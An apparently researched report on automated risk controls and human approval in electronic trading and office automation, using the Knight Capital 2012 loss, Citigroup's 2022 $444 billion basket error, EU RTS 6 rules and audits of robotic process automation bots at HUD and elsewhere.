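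The Chicago Fed's *Trading Infrastructure graphic* shows how a broker can limit customers' trading. The broker can make customers connect through its server, inspect the limits on the customer's server, or set limits on the exchange's server if the exchange offers this. It can also do none of these and rely on the exchange's checks.

Those checks were fairly basic. Clark and Ranjan (2011) interviewed staff at five exchanges for *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* All five capped the size of an order and the number of messages a firm could send in a given time. Only one offered limits on a firm's total position during the day, and these were optional. Staff at share and options exchanges explained that a firm that had sold a huge amount on their exchange might have bought the same amount on another, and so have little at risk.

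Some of these controls still involved people. One broker's software compared the value of each customer's account with the customer's deposit. If the account fell short, the software prepared an order to sell the customer's holdings, then held it briefly so that staff could stop it. That is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It works because selling off an account can wait a little, while an ordinary order often can't.

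### What a check costs

Comparing an order with a limit takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second, but trading firms compete over fractions that small. Each 100 miles between a firm's server and the exchange adds a delay of about a thousandth of a second, so many firms pay to keep their servers next to the exchange's matching engine.

A slow firm loses money in two ways. If two programs detect the same underpriced share, the first order to arrive gets it. A slow firm can also fail to update a standing offer before a rival trades on it. If it is offering to sell 300 shares at $20.00 and the price jumps to $20.05, a rival that buys them before the firm changes its offer makes $15 at its expense.

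In high-speed trading, the c in the cost rule is mostly the profit a firm loses when a check slows its orders and a faster rival takes the trade, whereas earlier it was the cost of a reviewer's time. The firm bears a little of this cost on every order, but the accident that the check would prevent may be years away or may never happen. A trader who drops a check will probably see better results that week.

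Trading accidents could cause large losses. In February 2008 a trader at MF Global, a futures broker, lost $141.5 million outside normal hours after the firm had removed trading limits to make its system faster. In 2003 an employee of an American trading firm who had nothing to do with its algorithms switched one on. The firm became insolvent within 16 seconds but didn't realise it for another 47 minutes.

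Brokers had another reason to check less, because customers who wanted speed could move to a competitor. Clark and Ranjan (2012), in *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, report that one broker had lost customers to rivals with fewer checks. A check on the exchange's server affects competition between brokers less, because it delays everyone on that exchange equally.

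### What trading firms told the Chicago Fed

The 2012 study drew on more than 30 interviews with trading firms, brokers, exchanges, clearing houses and technology vendors. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems said they applied fewer checks to some strategies to gain speed. A few said they changed old code and put it into live trading within minutes.

Some brokers and trading firms relied entirely on the exchange to catch bad orders. One exchange let market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) choose their own limits, and its staff told Clark and Ranjan that most set them too high to give any protection. An order could therefore pass through the trading firm, the broker and the exchange without meeting a limit tight enough to stop it.

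In interviews by the Chicago Fed, two of the four clearing brokers whose customers had direct access said they had seen an errant algorithm, meaning one that trades in ways its owner did not intend. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, and every exchange interviewed had also seen one. The Chicago Fed interviewed only nine such trading firms, and nothing suggests that it chose them at random. The interviewees also had no common definition of an errant algorithm. One exchange called them extremely infrequent, and another said that they or clearly mistaken trades occurred every day in thinly traded options. The interviews show that many people in the business had encountered the problem, but they don't give a rate per firm or per year.

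The Chicago Fed found no clear pattern in the causes, and the cases that the brokers described to Clark and Ranjan bear this out:

- In 2009 an exchange stopped acknowledging orders for almost two minutes, and one customer's program sent 999,000 of them in that time.
- A trading firm forgot to reset a message counter by hand at the end of the day. The next day it traded far more than it intended, 30 million shares in all, and lost $500,000.
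- In late 2010 a customer altered some old code, put it into use and lost a substantial sum in two minutes.
- In October 2008 a firm that was selling itself switched off its risk checks at the buyer's request, as a test. The checks had been blocking a fault that nobody knew about. In the 40 seconds around the market's close, the program bought $17 million to $18 million of securities that the firm could not pay for.

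The last case shows a problem with judging a check by how often staff notice it working. This check had been preventing a disaster without anyone knowing, so a firm looking for speed could easily have decided it was useless.

Repairs could also cause trouble. After one firm's algorithm ran out of control, the firm added checks and corrected the code, but the correction introduced a bug that caused a second incident.

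If the causes vary this much, a firm needs limits that work whatever the cause, such as a cap on orders per second or on the total position, because fixing past faults won't protect it. A cap on orders per second would be a natural defence against a program stuck in a loop, yet of the five brokers, only the one that refused direct access required it. The exchange in the 2009 case adopted a similar limit, and now accepts no new messages from a firm until it has acknowledged the old ones.

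Most of the brokers had a kill switch, but one pointed out that a very large American stock exchange didn't offer brokers one. Brokers had to phone or fax the exchange to cancel orders there.

### The market access rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, had already decided that firms would not fix this on their own. In November 2010 it adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, and most of it applied from July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily share volume. Some brokers refused to offer it, and the SEC worried that competition would force them to.

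In its main example, the SEC calculates how much exposure a faulty program could create before someone stops it. The program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes. By then it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The SEC concluded that the financial checks had to be automatic, so people set the limits in advance and software approves or rejects each order.

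Several of the rules for brokers address weaknesses that the interviews also found. A broker must count the orders it has sent, even if they haven't yet led to trades, because a fast program can send far too many before the first results come back. It may count them at less than full value if a tested model shows that most will never be filled. The broker must control the financial limits itself, so it can't rely on a customer's assurance that the customer has its own. Because exchanges can't see one another's trades, the broker can also divide a customer's limit among them. If a customer has a limit of $1 million and uses five exchanges, the broker can allow $200,000 on each, though it can't then move an unused part of the limit from one exchange to another.

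The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls but lets the broker set the numbers. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The SEC estimated that compliance would cost the 1,375 affected brokers a total of about $114 million at the start and $113 million a year afterwards. Some firms thought this was far too low and estimated that the technology alone would cost each broker between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year. The SEC accepted that the checks would slow orders and might put some small trading firms out of business, but thought the protection was worth it.

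The rule applied to every broker, so brokers also had less commercial reason to remove checks. One broker gained customers who previously had naked access elsewhere. Two others told Clark and Ranjan that the rule had made no difference to them.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, was subject to the new rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

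Knight used a router called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones, known as child orders, and send them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting step to an earlier part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone had switched it on after that, it would have kept sending orders indefinitely.

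In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a marker that determines which function the router runs. The flag would start the new function on servers with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

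From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

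When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. While processing 212 small customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

The unwanted positions went into an account that Knight used for trades its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that would stop trading. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened. Their monitoring screen sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted ones had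 come from.

The technicians looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so the flag now started it there as well.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. It eventually lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10.2 million for each minute of trading, though the final figure also depended on the prices at which Knight closed the positions. At that rate, the losses during a one-minute phone call to an exchange would exceed what most brokers would spend on checks in years, even by the industry's own estimates. The total loss was about four times what the SEC had expected all 1,375 brokers to spend on initial compliance with the rule.

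Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. By then the company had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

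### Would more human approval have helped?

Whether a person's approval would have helped depends on what that person was approving.

Nobody could have approved the child orders individually. SMARS made about 1,500 trades a second and sent at least that many orders. At five seconds per order, Knight would have needed about 7,400 clerks, and the delay would have driven its customers to faster brokers long before August 2012.

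Having a clerk approve each of the 212 customer orders would not have prevented the loss, even though they came in slowly enough to review, at fewer than five a minute. Nothing was wrong with the orders, and the error occurred later, inside SMARS. Knight's automatic checks had a similar weakness, because several came before the router but too few came at the point where orders left for the market. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have shown the problem almost immediately.

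Reviewing the software release is much more promising. Releases are rare, and checking eight servers doesn't take long. The SEC thought a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have caught the missed server and prevented the incident. Suppose the check costs $100 and has a 50% chance of catching an error that would lose $460 million. Under the cost rule, the check is worthwhile if such an error occurs more than once in 2.3 million releases.

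A second technician might not have caught the mistake. One who only read and signed a note saying that the code was on every server would have added no more than the third approver did at Citibank. The reviewer has to look at the servers or run a program that compares them. The SEC was also working backwards from a known failure, which makes the missing check look more obvious than it was. It had no figures on how many bad releases second technicians catch at other firms.

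In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule required, after receiving a report in which eight senior employees had made their own certifications. The certificate should have stated that Knight's controls complied with the rule, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the chief executive didn't notice. In the compliance review behind the certificate, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS failed.

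People could also have stopped SMARS sooner. If they had disconnected it after five minutes, the loss would have been about $51 million at the average rate. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians kept trying to repair it.

An automatic limit would have been faster than any of them. Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion and grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about one second. The account also held positions from other sources, so a limit that tight might have halted healthy trading on ordinary days. But even a limit of $200 million, a hundred times higher, would have stopped SMARS in under a minute and a half. The Chicago Fed lists caps on positions, losses and the number of orders among the controls that might have contained the damage. The SEC notes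 that Knight had a similar control in one of its trading groups, where losses triggered an automatic shutdown of some strategies.

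## Trading controls after regulation, 2013 to 2026

The American rule that applied to Knight required automatic limits on orders but had few requirements for how a firm should test or release its software. European rules cover the whole life of a trading program. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, took effect in January 2018. Its detailed requirements for algorithms are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6. Britain kept this regulation after leaving the EU.

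### What RTS 6 requires

A bank that writes a program to split large orders into small ones and sell them over the day must test it away from its live systems and check that it works with each exchange's software. The bank must also limit the number of securities the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of exchanges it uses. At first, these limits should be cautious and staff should watch the program more closely than usual. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the release.

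Once the program is live, software checks every order against limits on price, value and size, and caps the number of messages. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The bank needs a kill switch that can cancel any or all of its open orders, so it must always know which program, trader or client each order came from. Every year it must assess its own compliance and test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. Internal auditors check the resulting report, and senior management approves it.

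| Event | Human approval under RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| The firm releases or substantially updates an algorithm | A designated person authorises it |
| The firm makes a material change to its live systems | A designated person reviews it first |
| The algorithm sends an order within its limits | None |
| An order exceeds a limit | Software blocks it. In exceptional cases the firm may release it after a check by risk staff and a designated person's authorisation |
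| A strategy runs more times in a row than its limit allows | Software switches it off until a designated employee turns it back on |

People set the limits and software approves each order, as under the American rule, but a person must also authorise the algorithm itself. A badly chosen limit applies to every order until someone reviews it.

A firm can still have a trader approve each order, but this doesn't exempt it from the rules on algorithmic trading, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. If a computer chose the price, timing or quantity, the trading is algorithmic even if a person clicked "send".

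RTS 6 lets each firm set its own numerical limits. For example, it requires a maximum order value that stops "uncommonly large" orders, but the firm decides how large that is.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Two British regulators investigated what happened at Citigroup's London trading arm on 2 May 2022. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of large banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave in markets. This account draws on the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

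On a public holiday in Britain, a trader on the Delta One desk, which sells clients products that follow share prices, wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool that works out how much of each share to sell wasn't available, so the trader picked a ready-made European index in the desk's order system.

The system had one field for the order's dollar value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

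The trader did check the total before continuing, but the field they checked calculated it by multiplying the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the number a correct order would have had. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 8:56 a.m. the system displayed 711 warnings in a window that had room for 18. There were 65 hard blocks and 646 soft blocks, the latter mostly for orders above $50 million in a single stock or above 30% of its normal daily volume. One soft block applied to the whole basket, with a threshold of $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing data it stated only that the system couldn't find the total.

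The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling down. The hard blocks cancelled 58 of the orders. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation window that showed the value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion.

This warning showed an amount more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell, whereas the one that Citibank's staff dismissed before paying Revlon's lenders didn't show an amount. Showing people the right number evidently isn't enough if they have just clicked past 711 warnings and believe they have already checked the total.

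### What reached the market

The remaining orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system. The FCA traces the basket through each stage:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Received for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
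| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The regulators give different figures for what reached the algorithm because they measure at different points. The PRA uses $196 billion, the value of the orders that left the order system. The FCA's press release uses $189 billion, which leaves out seven orders, worth $7 billion, that CitiSmart didn't accept because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday. The press release adds that $7 billion to the $248 billion that the hard blocks stopped, and so puts the amount blocked at $255 billion.

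The last two rows add up to $187.6 billion, $1.4 billion less than the total received. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, so the FCA may have left those sales out of both rows. Rounding could also explain the gap.

CitiSmart sold less than 1% of what it received because its algorithm spread each order over the day. This slowed the sales, though nobody had designed it to contain mistakes. Even so, the sales averaged about $100 million a minute. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million for each minute of trading, roughly a third of Knight's rate.

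### Limits that were missing or too loose

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the block cancelled any basket above $4 billion. The London desk had no such block, and neither regulator explains why. The FCA concluded that the New York block would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added the block in London on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error.

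London did have a hard block of $2 billion on each stock, which Citigroup cut to $250 million three days after the error. A limit on each stock is weak protection against an oversized basket, because it applies to each stock separately. With 349 stocks, the old limit allowed a basket of up to $698 billion, more than the mistaken one, and the new limit would still allow $87 billion.

The $4 billion block is also loose, at 69 times what the trader meant to sell. If the trader had multiplied the order by 50 instead of several thousand, the basket would have come to $2.9 billion and passed the block. A much lower block would stop more mistakes but also more legitimate orders.

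Another hard block stopped any order above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it applied only to orders sent directly to an exchange. Orders that went through CitiSmart's algorithms had only the soft block at 30%. An algorithm can reduce a large order's effect on the price by selling gradually, but selling a holding as large as a normal day's trading will move the price however slowly it is done. According to the FCA, the 95% block would have cancelled every order in the basket.

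CitiSmart also suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, which was a reasonable response to the large price swings during the pandemic, but nobody reviewed the change for the next two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within the week.

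### Alerts that nobody acted on

Within six seconds, the monitoring system listed 284 orders on a screen, each above $25 million, and showed that they all came from one trader. RTS 6 requires alerts to appear within five seconds, but it requires staff to respond only "in a timely manner".

The team that normally watched this screen was on scheduled leave and had had a vacancy for a year. Eight minutes before the error, it handed over to another desk, which usually monitored orders from outside clients. When the market fell, staff on that desk answered clients' questions about it, called other trading desks and read the newswires to find the cause, but they didn't pass on the 284 alerts.

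A second team was responsible for independent monitoring. CitiSmart generated 234 alerts about suspended orders, but the team's system filtered out 226 of them, so the team saw only eight. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. When nobody replied, it followed up four hours later.

The trader discovered the error about 15 minutes after entering it, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. At 9:07 the desk's risk system showed a growing bet of $800 million against European shares, when it should have shown that the desk would gain if about $1.1 billion of shares rose. Finding and cancelling the order took another three and a half minutes and several attempts.

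### Soft blocks in practice

A soft block is useful only if people stop when they see it. In November 2020, 18 months before the large error, another Delta One order at Citigroup went wrong after a software update applied the wrong price limits. The trader had received a warning about limit prices and closed it. The trader explained that traders often saw that warning because of problems with market data.

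Citigroup's auditors reported in August 2020 that managers of share trading in Europe, the Middle East and Africa didn't monitor overrides of soft blocks, which are warnings that traders can override. The bank therefore couldn't know how often traders were right to override or how often the blocks caught errors, although traders were already making a decision at each one. People who approve AI agents' actions one at a time can also fail to monitor their decisions.

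ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as entering the order's details again. This would slow them down, but it might not have helped in London, where the trader believed 58 million was the correct entry and could easily have typed it into the same field twice. It would have been better to make the trader enter the order's total value in dollars and have the software compare that with its own figure. The trader's $58 million would then have conflicted with the software's $444 billion, provided the software didn't rely on the same broken data feed.

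ESMA is stricter about hard blocks. Traders must not get around them by splitting an order, and any change to a hard-block limit should involve the risk and compliance departments. ESMA also wants repeated soft-block warnings to alert monitoring staff, so that someone besides the person who made the mistake sees them.

### Four years of warnings

Citigroup had reason to know that its controls were weak. The PRA lists three smaller incidents in the four years before the large one:

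- In May 2018 a client wanted to move a large shareholding to Citigroup, which meant buying and selling the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff noticed one rejection in time and bought 2 million shares, but they missed the other until the market had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when it fell back the next day.
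- In November 2020 the wrong price limits slowed down the Delta One order. The loss was minor.
- In May 2021 a fault sent about 600 orders a second to an exchange, more than a million in all. In January the business had asked programmers to remove a check that another system already performed. A bug switched off several other controls at the same time, including the one that catches duplicate orders. Nobody at Citigroup noticed for four months, and it was the exchange that spotted the orders.

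Traders also changed limits without approval. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they made about 985 changes to a cap on the size of automated price quotes, not knowing that they needed permission from a risk committee. Only 31 of the changes raised the cap, so most were probably harmless, but the committee had no chance to block those 31.

Citigroup's internal auditors judged 79% of the Delta One desk's controls effective in June 2018 and 61% in November 2020. The second audit covered 31 controls and the first only 19, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Of the 31, only three were automated, and only eight were meant to prevent errors, while the rest were meant to detect them afterwards. The PRA told Citigroup in 2019, 2020 and 2021 that its controls fell short. In November 2021 it ordered an outside review of the technology behind the bank's high-frequency trading.

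After the 2018 incident, Citigroup made CitiSmart check orders against each exchange's size limit. A self-assessment in March 2021 led to 59 further actions, and the bank fixed the software fault of May 2021 within two days. It also fixed a significant majority of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had found before the period under investigation ended in May 2022, and planned to fix the rest by the end of 2025. An outside consultant confirmed some of the improvements.

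Much of this work addressed known problems. The PRA doesn't describe any audit finding that London lacked New York's basket limit. Citigroup might have found the gap by comparing the desks' controls. It might also have found it by following a deliberately wrong order through all its systems, instead of testing each one separately.

The PRA also chose these warnings in hindsight. A bank of this size produces many critical audits, and most don't precede a disaster. In August 2020 the PRA had written to trading firms generally about weak controls, including hard and soft blocks on large trades. So Citigroup was probably not the only bank with such weaknesses, and the warnings alone couldn't have shown which bank would have the accident.

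In May 2024 the PRA fined Citigroup £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. BaFin, Germany's regulator, fined the bank's German arm another €13 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The German arm had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithms to London but remained responsible for it, according to Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024).

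### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate limits that applied to orders before they reached the market. The firms released algorithms slowly and in stages, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many reviewed an established algorithm again before using it in a new market.

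Firms were less consistent in how they assigned responsibility for the controls. Some hadn't written down who owned which limit, or who was allowed to operate each algorithm. Some tested their algorithms against only a narrow range of market conditions. Compliance staff at some firms knew the algorithms well enough to challenge the people who built them, while at others they had a weak understanding of the controls. A few firms' annual self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6.

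The FCA's previous review, in February 2018, called on firms to keep better records of development and testing, give more attention to the risk of improper trading and better identify which activities counted as algorithmic. By 2025 the self-assessments were better and most firms had a complete list of their algorithms. But some firms still had poor testing records, and some considered improper trading mainly after the trades had happened. The FCA doesn't say the two reviews covered the same firms, so part of the difference may come from which firms it reviewed.

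The finding that all ten firms had adequate limits is encouraging, but it rests mainly on their documents, a data request and meetings. In November 2020 Citigroup's own auditors judged that the automatic checks in one part of its electronic trading were working effectively. Two months later, a software change switched off several such checks without anyone noticing, and a review of documents would probably have missed it too.

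ESMA's briefing draws on a 2024 EU-wide review, which followed the sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. It found that most firms had built limits into their trading, but their methods differed and were "not always robust". In November 2026 the FCA again warned banks about their trading controls. Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reports that the warning followed failures that led to undetected gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions.

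Algorithms that learn from new data make approval at release less reliable. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material, untested change. The firm would then be running a program it had not authorised, even though no single update was large enough to require a new authorisation. So far this concerns relatively few firms in Britain. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found still only limited use of AI for autonomous trading.

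### Did incidents become rarer?

Nobody has published figures that would show whether the controls have reduced trading accidents. Citigroup lost about a tenth as much in 2022 as Knight did in 2012, but two accidents that became famous for their size can't establish a trend. Fines are also a poor measure, because they depend on what regulators choose to investigate and come years later. Outsiders know about Citigroup's three smaller incidents only because regulators investigated the large one.

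A useful count of incidents would need a common definition, such as any unintended order that reached an exchange. It would also need the number of firms, algorithms and orders in each year, because trading volumes change. It would have to start well before 2018, when RTS 6 took effect. Even then, better monitoring could make incidents appear more common by revealing some that firms used to miss.

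Serious accidents are probably too rare to show by themselves whether a rule worked. Suppose there were ten in the five years before a rule and five in the five years after it. If the rule had no effect and the 15 accidents fell into the two periods at random, there would be about a 15% chance of five or fewer in the second period.

Data on near misses would give an answer sooner because they are more frequent. Firms could report how many orders their hard blocks stopped, how many of those were real mistakes, how often traders overrode soft blocks and how long each faulty algorithm ran before someone stopped it. Supervisors have the power to ask for these figures, but the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, states that the regulator had made no further data requests since finishing its review of the ten firms.

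Citigroup may have some of the most useful data. For nine years its New York desk had a hard block on baskets and its London desk didn't. The number of mistaken baskets the block stopped in New York would give a rough idea of how many a desk like London's could expect, but neither regulator's notice includes that figure.

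## Robotic process automation in offices, 2012 to 2025

Most office programs were not designed to exchange data with one another, so clerks read figures from one screen and typed them into another. Around 2012, software companies began to sell robotic process automation (RPA) programs, or bots, to do this copying through the same screens. Strömberg (2018) explains in *Robotic Process Automation of office work* that a bot is relatively simple to install because it does not change the underlying systems.

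### How a bot copies an invoice

Suppose a firm receives invoices in its purchasing program and needs them in its accounting program. An employee sets up a bot to open the next invoice, copy the supplier number, invoice number and total, switch to the accounting program, paste each value into its box and click "Save". The bot finds each box by its internal name, its position or a picture of it, depending on how the employee set it up, without interpreting what the box is for.

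Suppose an update to the accounting program renames the "Total" box. A bot that searches for the box by name finds nothing and stops. The invoices pile up, but staff notice in the morning. If the update inserts a "Discount" box just above "Total", a bot that always types the amount into the third box will enter a $2,000 total as a discount. It could repeat the error on 500 invoices overnight, whereas a clerk would probably have noticed it on the first.

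Unusual documents cause the same two kinds of failure. A credit note, which a supplier issues to give money back, may differ from an invoice by only one word in the heading. If the designer didn't plan for credit notes, the bot may record a refund as a bill. The designer can add a rule for credit notes and have the bot send other odd documents to a person, much as banks do with their repair queues, but the bot can only send those it recognises as odd. The firm therefore also needs to check the results, for example by comparing the day's totals in the two programs.

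### Attended and unattended bots

A worker starts an attended bot when it is needed and can usually watch it work. The bot might fill in a form and leave the worker to click "Save", which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An unattended bot, which is at level 7 or 8, runs on a server with nobody watching, either on a schedule or whenever new work arrives.

The two kinds also raise different questions about access. The US housing department, HUD, required an attended bot to use the login of the worker who started it, so that the bot could open only what the worker was allowed to open. A 2023 report by the department's inspector general, *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective*, describes a bot that used its own login instead. A worker could have used the bot to see restricted information, and the database would not have shown which worker was searching.

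Attended bots can also save less time than they appear to. One HUD office found that the worker who started its bot couldn't do anything else on the assigned machine until the bot finished. An official said the office would not have chosen RPA for that work if it had known this.

### Which work firms gave to bots

Telefónica O2, a British mobile phone company, was an early large user of robotic process automation. Its back-office work, outsourced to India, came to more than a million transactions a month, according to Best Practice AI's *Telefonica O2 automates processing of more than 35% of outsourced business processes*. The company wanted to cut costs and stop relying on offshore hiring whenever the workload jumped.

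*Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes how the company began by automating two simple, frequent tasks. These were SIM swaps, which move a customer's number to a new SIM card, and applying credits that someone had already calculated. By 2015, about 160 bots handled 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month. If a clerk would have needed three minutes for each transaction, that was roughly 22,500 hours of work a month.

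Xchanging, which did back-office work for the London insurance market, is the subject of Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2015), in *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging*. It had 27 bots handling about 120,000 transactions a month. Both companies looked for much the same kind of work, and the criteria affect labour and errors differently:

| Criterion | Effect on labour | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
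| High volume | Spreads the cost of the bot over more cases | Lets an unnoticed fault do more damage |
| Stable rules and screens | Reduces repairs to the bot | Reduces wrong entries after a change |
| Data in standard fields | Leaves less for staff to retype | Reduces misreadings |
| Few exceptions | Leaves fewer cases for staff | Gives the bot fewer chances to apply the wrong rule |

Volume matters only for saving labour. The other three criteria also reduce errors, but a firm that cared only about labour would still use them, because every exception takes up a clerk's time.

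None of the four criteria measures how much harm a wrong entry would do or whether the firm could undo it. Sending reminder e-mails and changing suppliers' bank details might involve the same volume and equally simple rules, so the two tasks would rank equally. But an error in bank details can send a payment to a stranger, while a mistaken reminder is only a nuisance, so under the cost rule the change of bank details is much more likely to justify a person's approval.

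The case studies are good evidence of what successful adopters did, but they can't show that unsuccessful ones chose differently. Lacity and Willcocks's wider research has a similar limit. *Smart Service Automation* describes how they surveyed 143 outsourcing professionals and interviewed 48 people, including advisers and sellers of the software, to find out which practices bring benefits. Strömberg interviewed 13 people at five large Finnish corporations, nearly all of them managers, and found largely the same benefits and challenges as the earlier studies.

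At both O2 and Xchanging, the operations side led the work. *The IT Function and Robotic Process Automation* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015) discusses the awkward position this created for IT departments, which often joined late. If either group runs the bots alone, it will miss something that can break them, because operations staff know which invoices are unusual and the IT department knows when a screen is about to change.

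### The claim that 30 to 50% of first projects fail

Articles about RPA often repeat that 30 to 50% of first projects fail. The figure comes from *Get ready for robots* (2016), in which the consulting firm Ernst & Young wrote that it had seen "as many as" that share fail. The firm did not say how many projects it had seen or how it defined failure. It blamed common mistakes in planning and management, the kind of problem that companies pay consultants to fix.

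Later writers tended to drop the words "as many as", and so turned Ernst & Young's impression of the projects it had seen into a general failure rate. Failure may well have been common, but the figure is nearly useless as a statistic because nobody can tell what the firm counted.

The share of HUD's bots that failed depends heavily on how failure is defined. The department reported 14 bots in use, two of which were parts of another bot, and at least nine more that it never finished. That makes at least 21 distinct bots, of which staff were using seven. If an unused bot counts as a failure, two-thirds of them failed. If only a bot that doesn't work or gives wrong results counts, HUD OIG mentions just a few failures, though several other bots never got far enough to be tested in use. If a bot fails when it costs more than it saves, nearly all of them could have failed, but HUD didn't track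 the costs.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the US government's buildings and much of its purchasing, had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones in December 2022. The retired bots were 17% of the total, but this isn't a failure rate, because some may have worked well until the agency no longer needed them.

### What the auditors found

HUD claimed in March 2022 that its bots saved 13,644 hours of work a year. HUD's inspector general asked the offices that used them and estimated the savings at about 1,015 hours, or 7% of the claim. Two-thirds of the claimed hours came from one bot meant to help staff check which of the department's spending commitments were still open. It took about three years to build, and by then staff had done the work by hand.

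Other bots were never likely to pay for themselves. HUD spent at least $489,885 on a bot to e-mail employees who were late with their security training, and had not yet put it to use. The bot was expected to save 100 hours a year. If staff time costs $50 an hour, it would take 98 years to recover its cost. HUD OIG thought the department's ordinary spreadsheet and e-mail programs could have done the job.

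The IT office took its figures from early estimates and didn't check them against actual use. Only two employees managed the bots, and both had other duties. The office didn't know that two bots weren't operating, or that staff were using a third for real work in a test environment.

HUD knew even less about its bots' errors. Its system could store a central log of what every bot did, but it wasn't doing so, and neither the officials nor the contractor who ran it had noticed. Without the logs, the department couldn't calculate an error rate. One office told HUD OIG that it might return to doing the work by hand because its bot gave inaccurate results, but this came to light only because an auditor asked.

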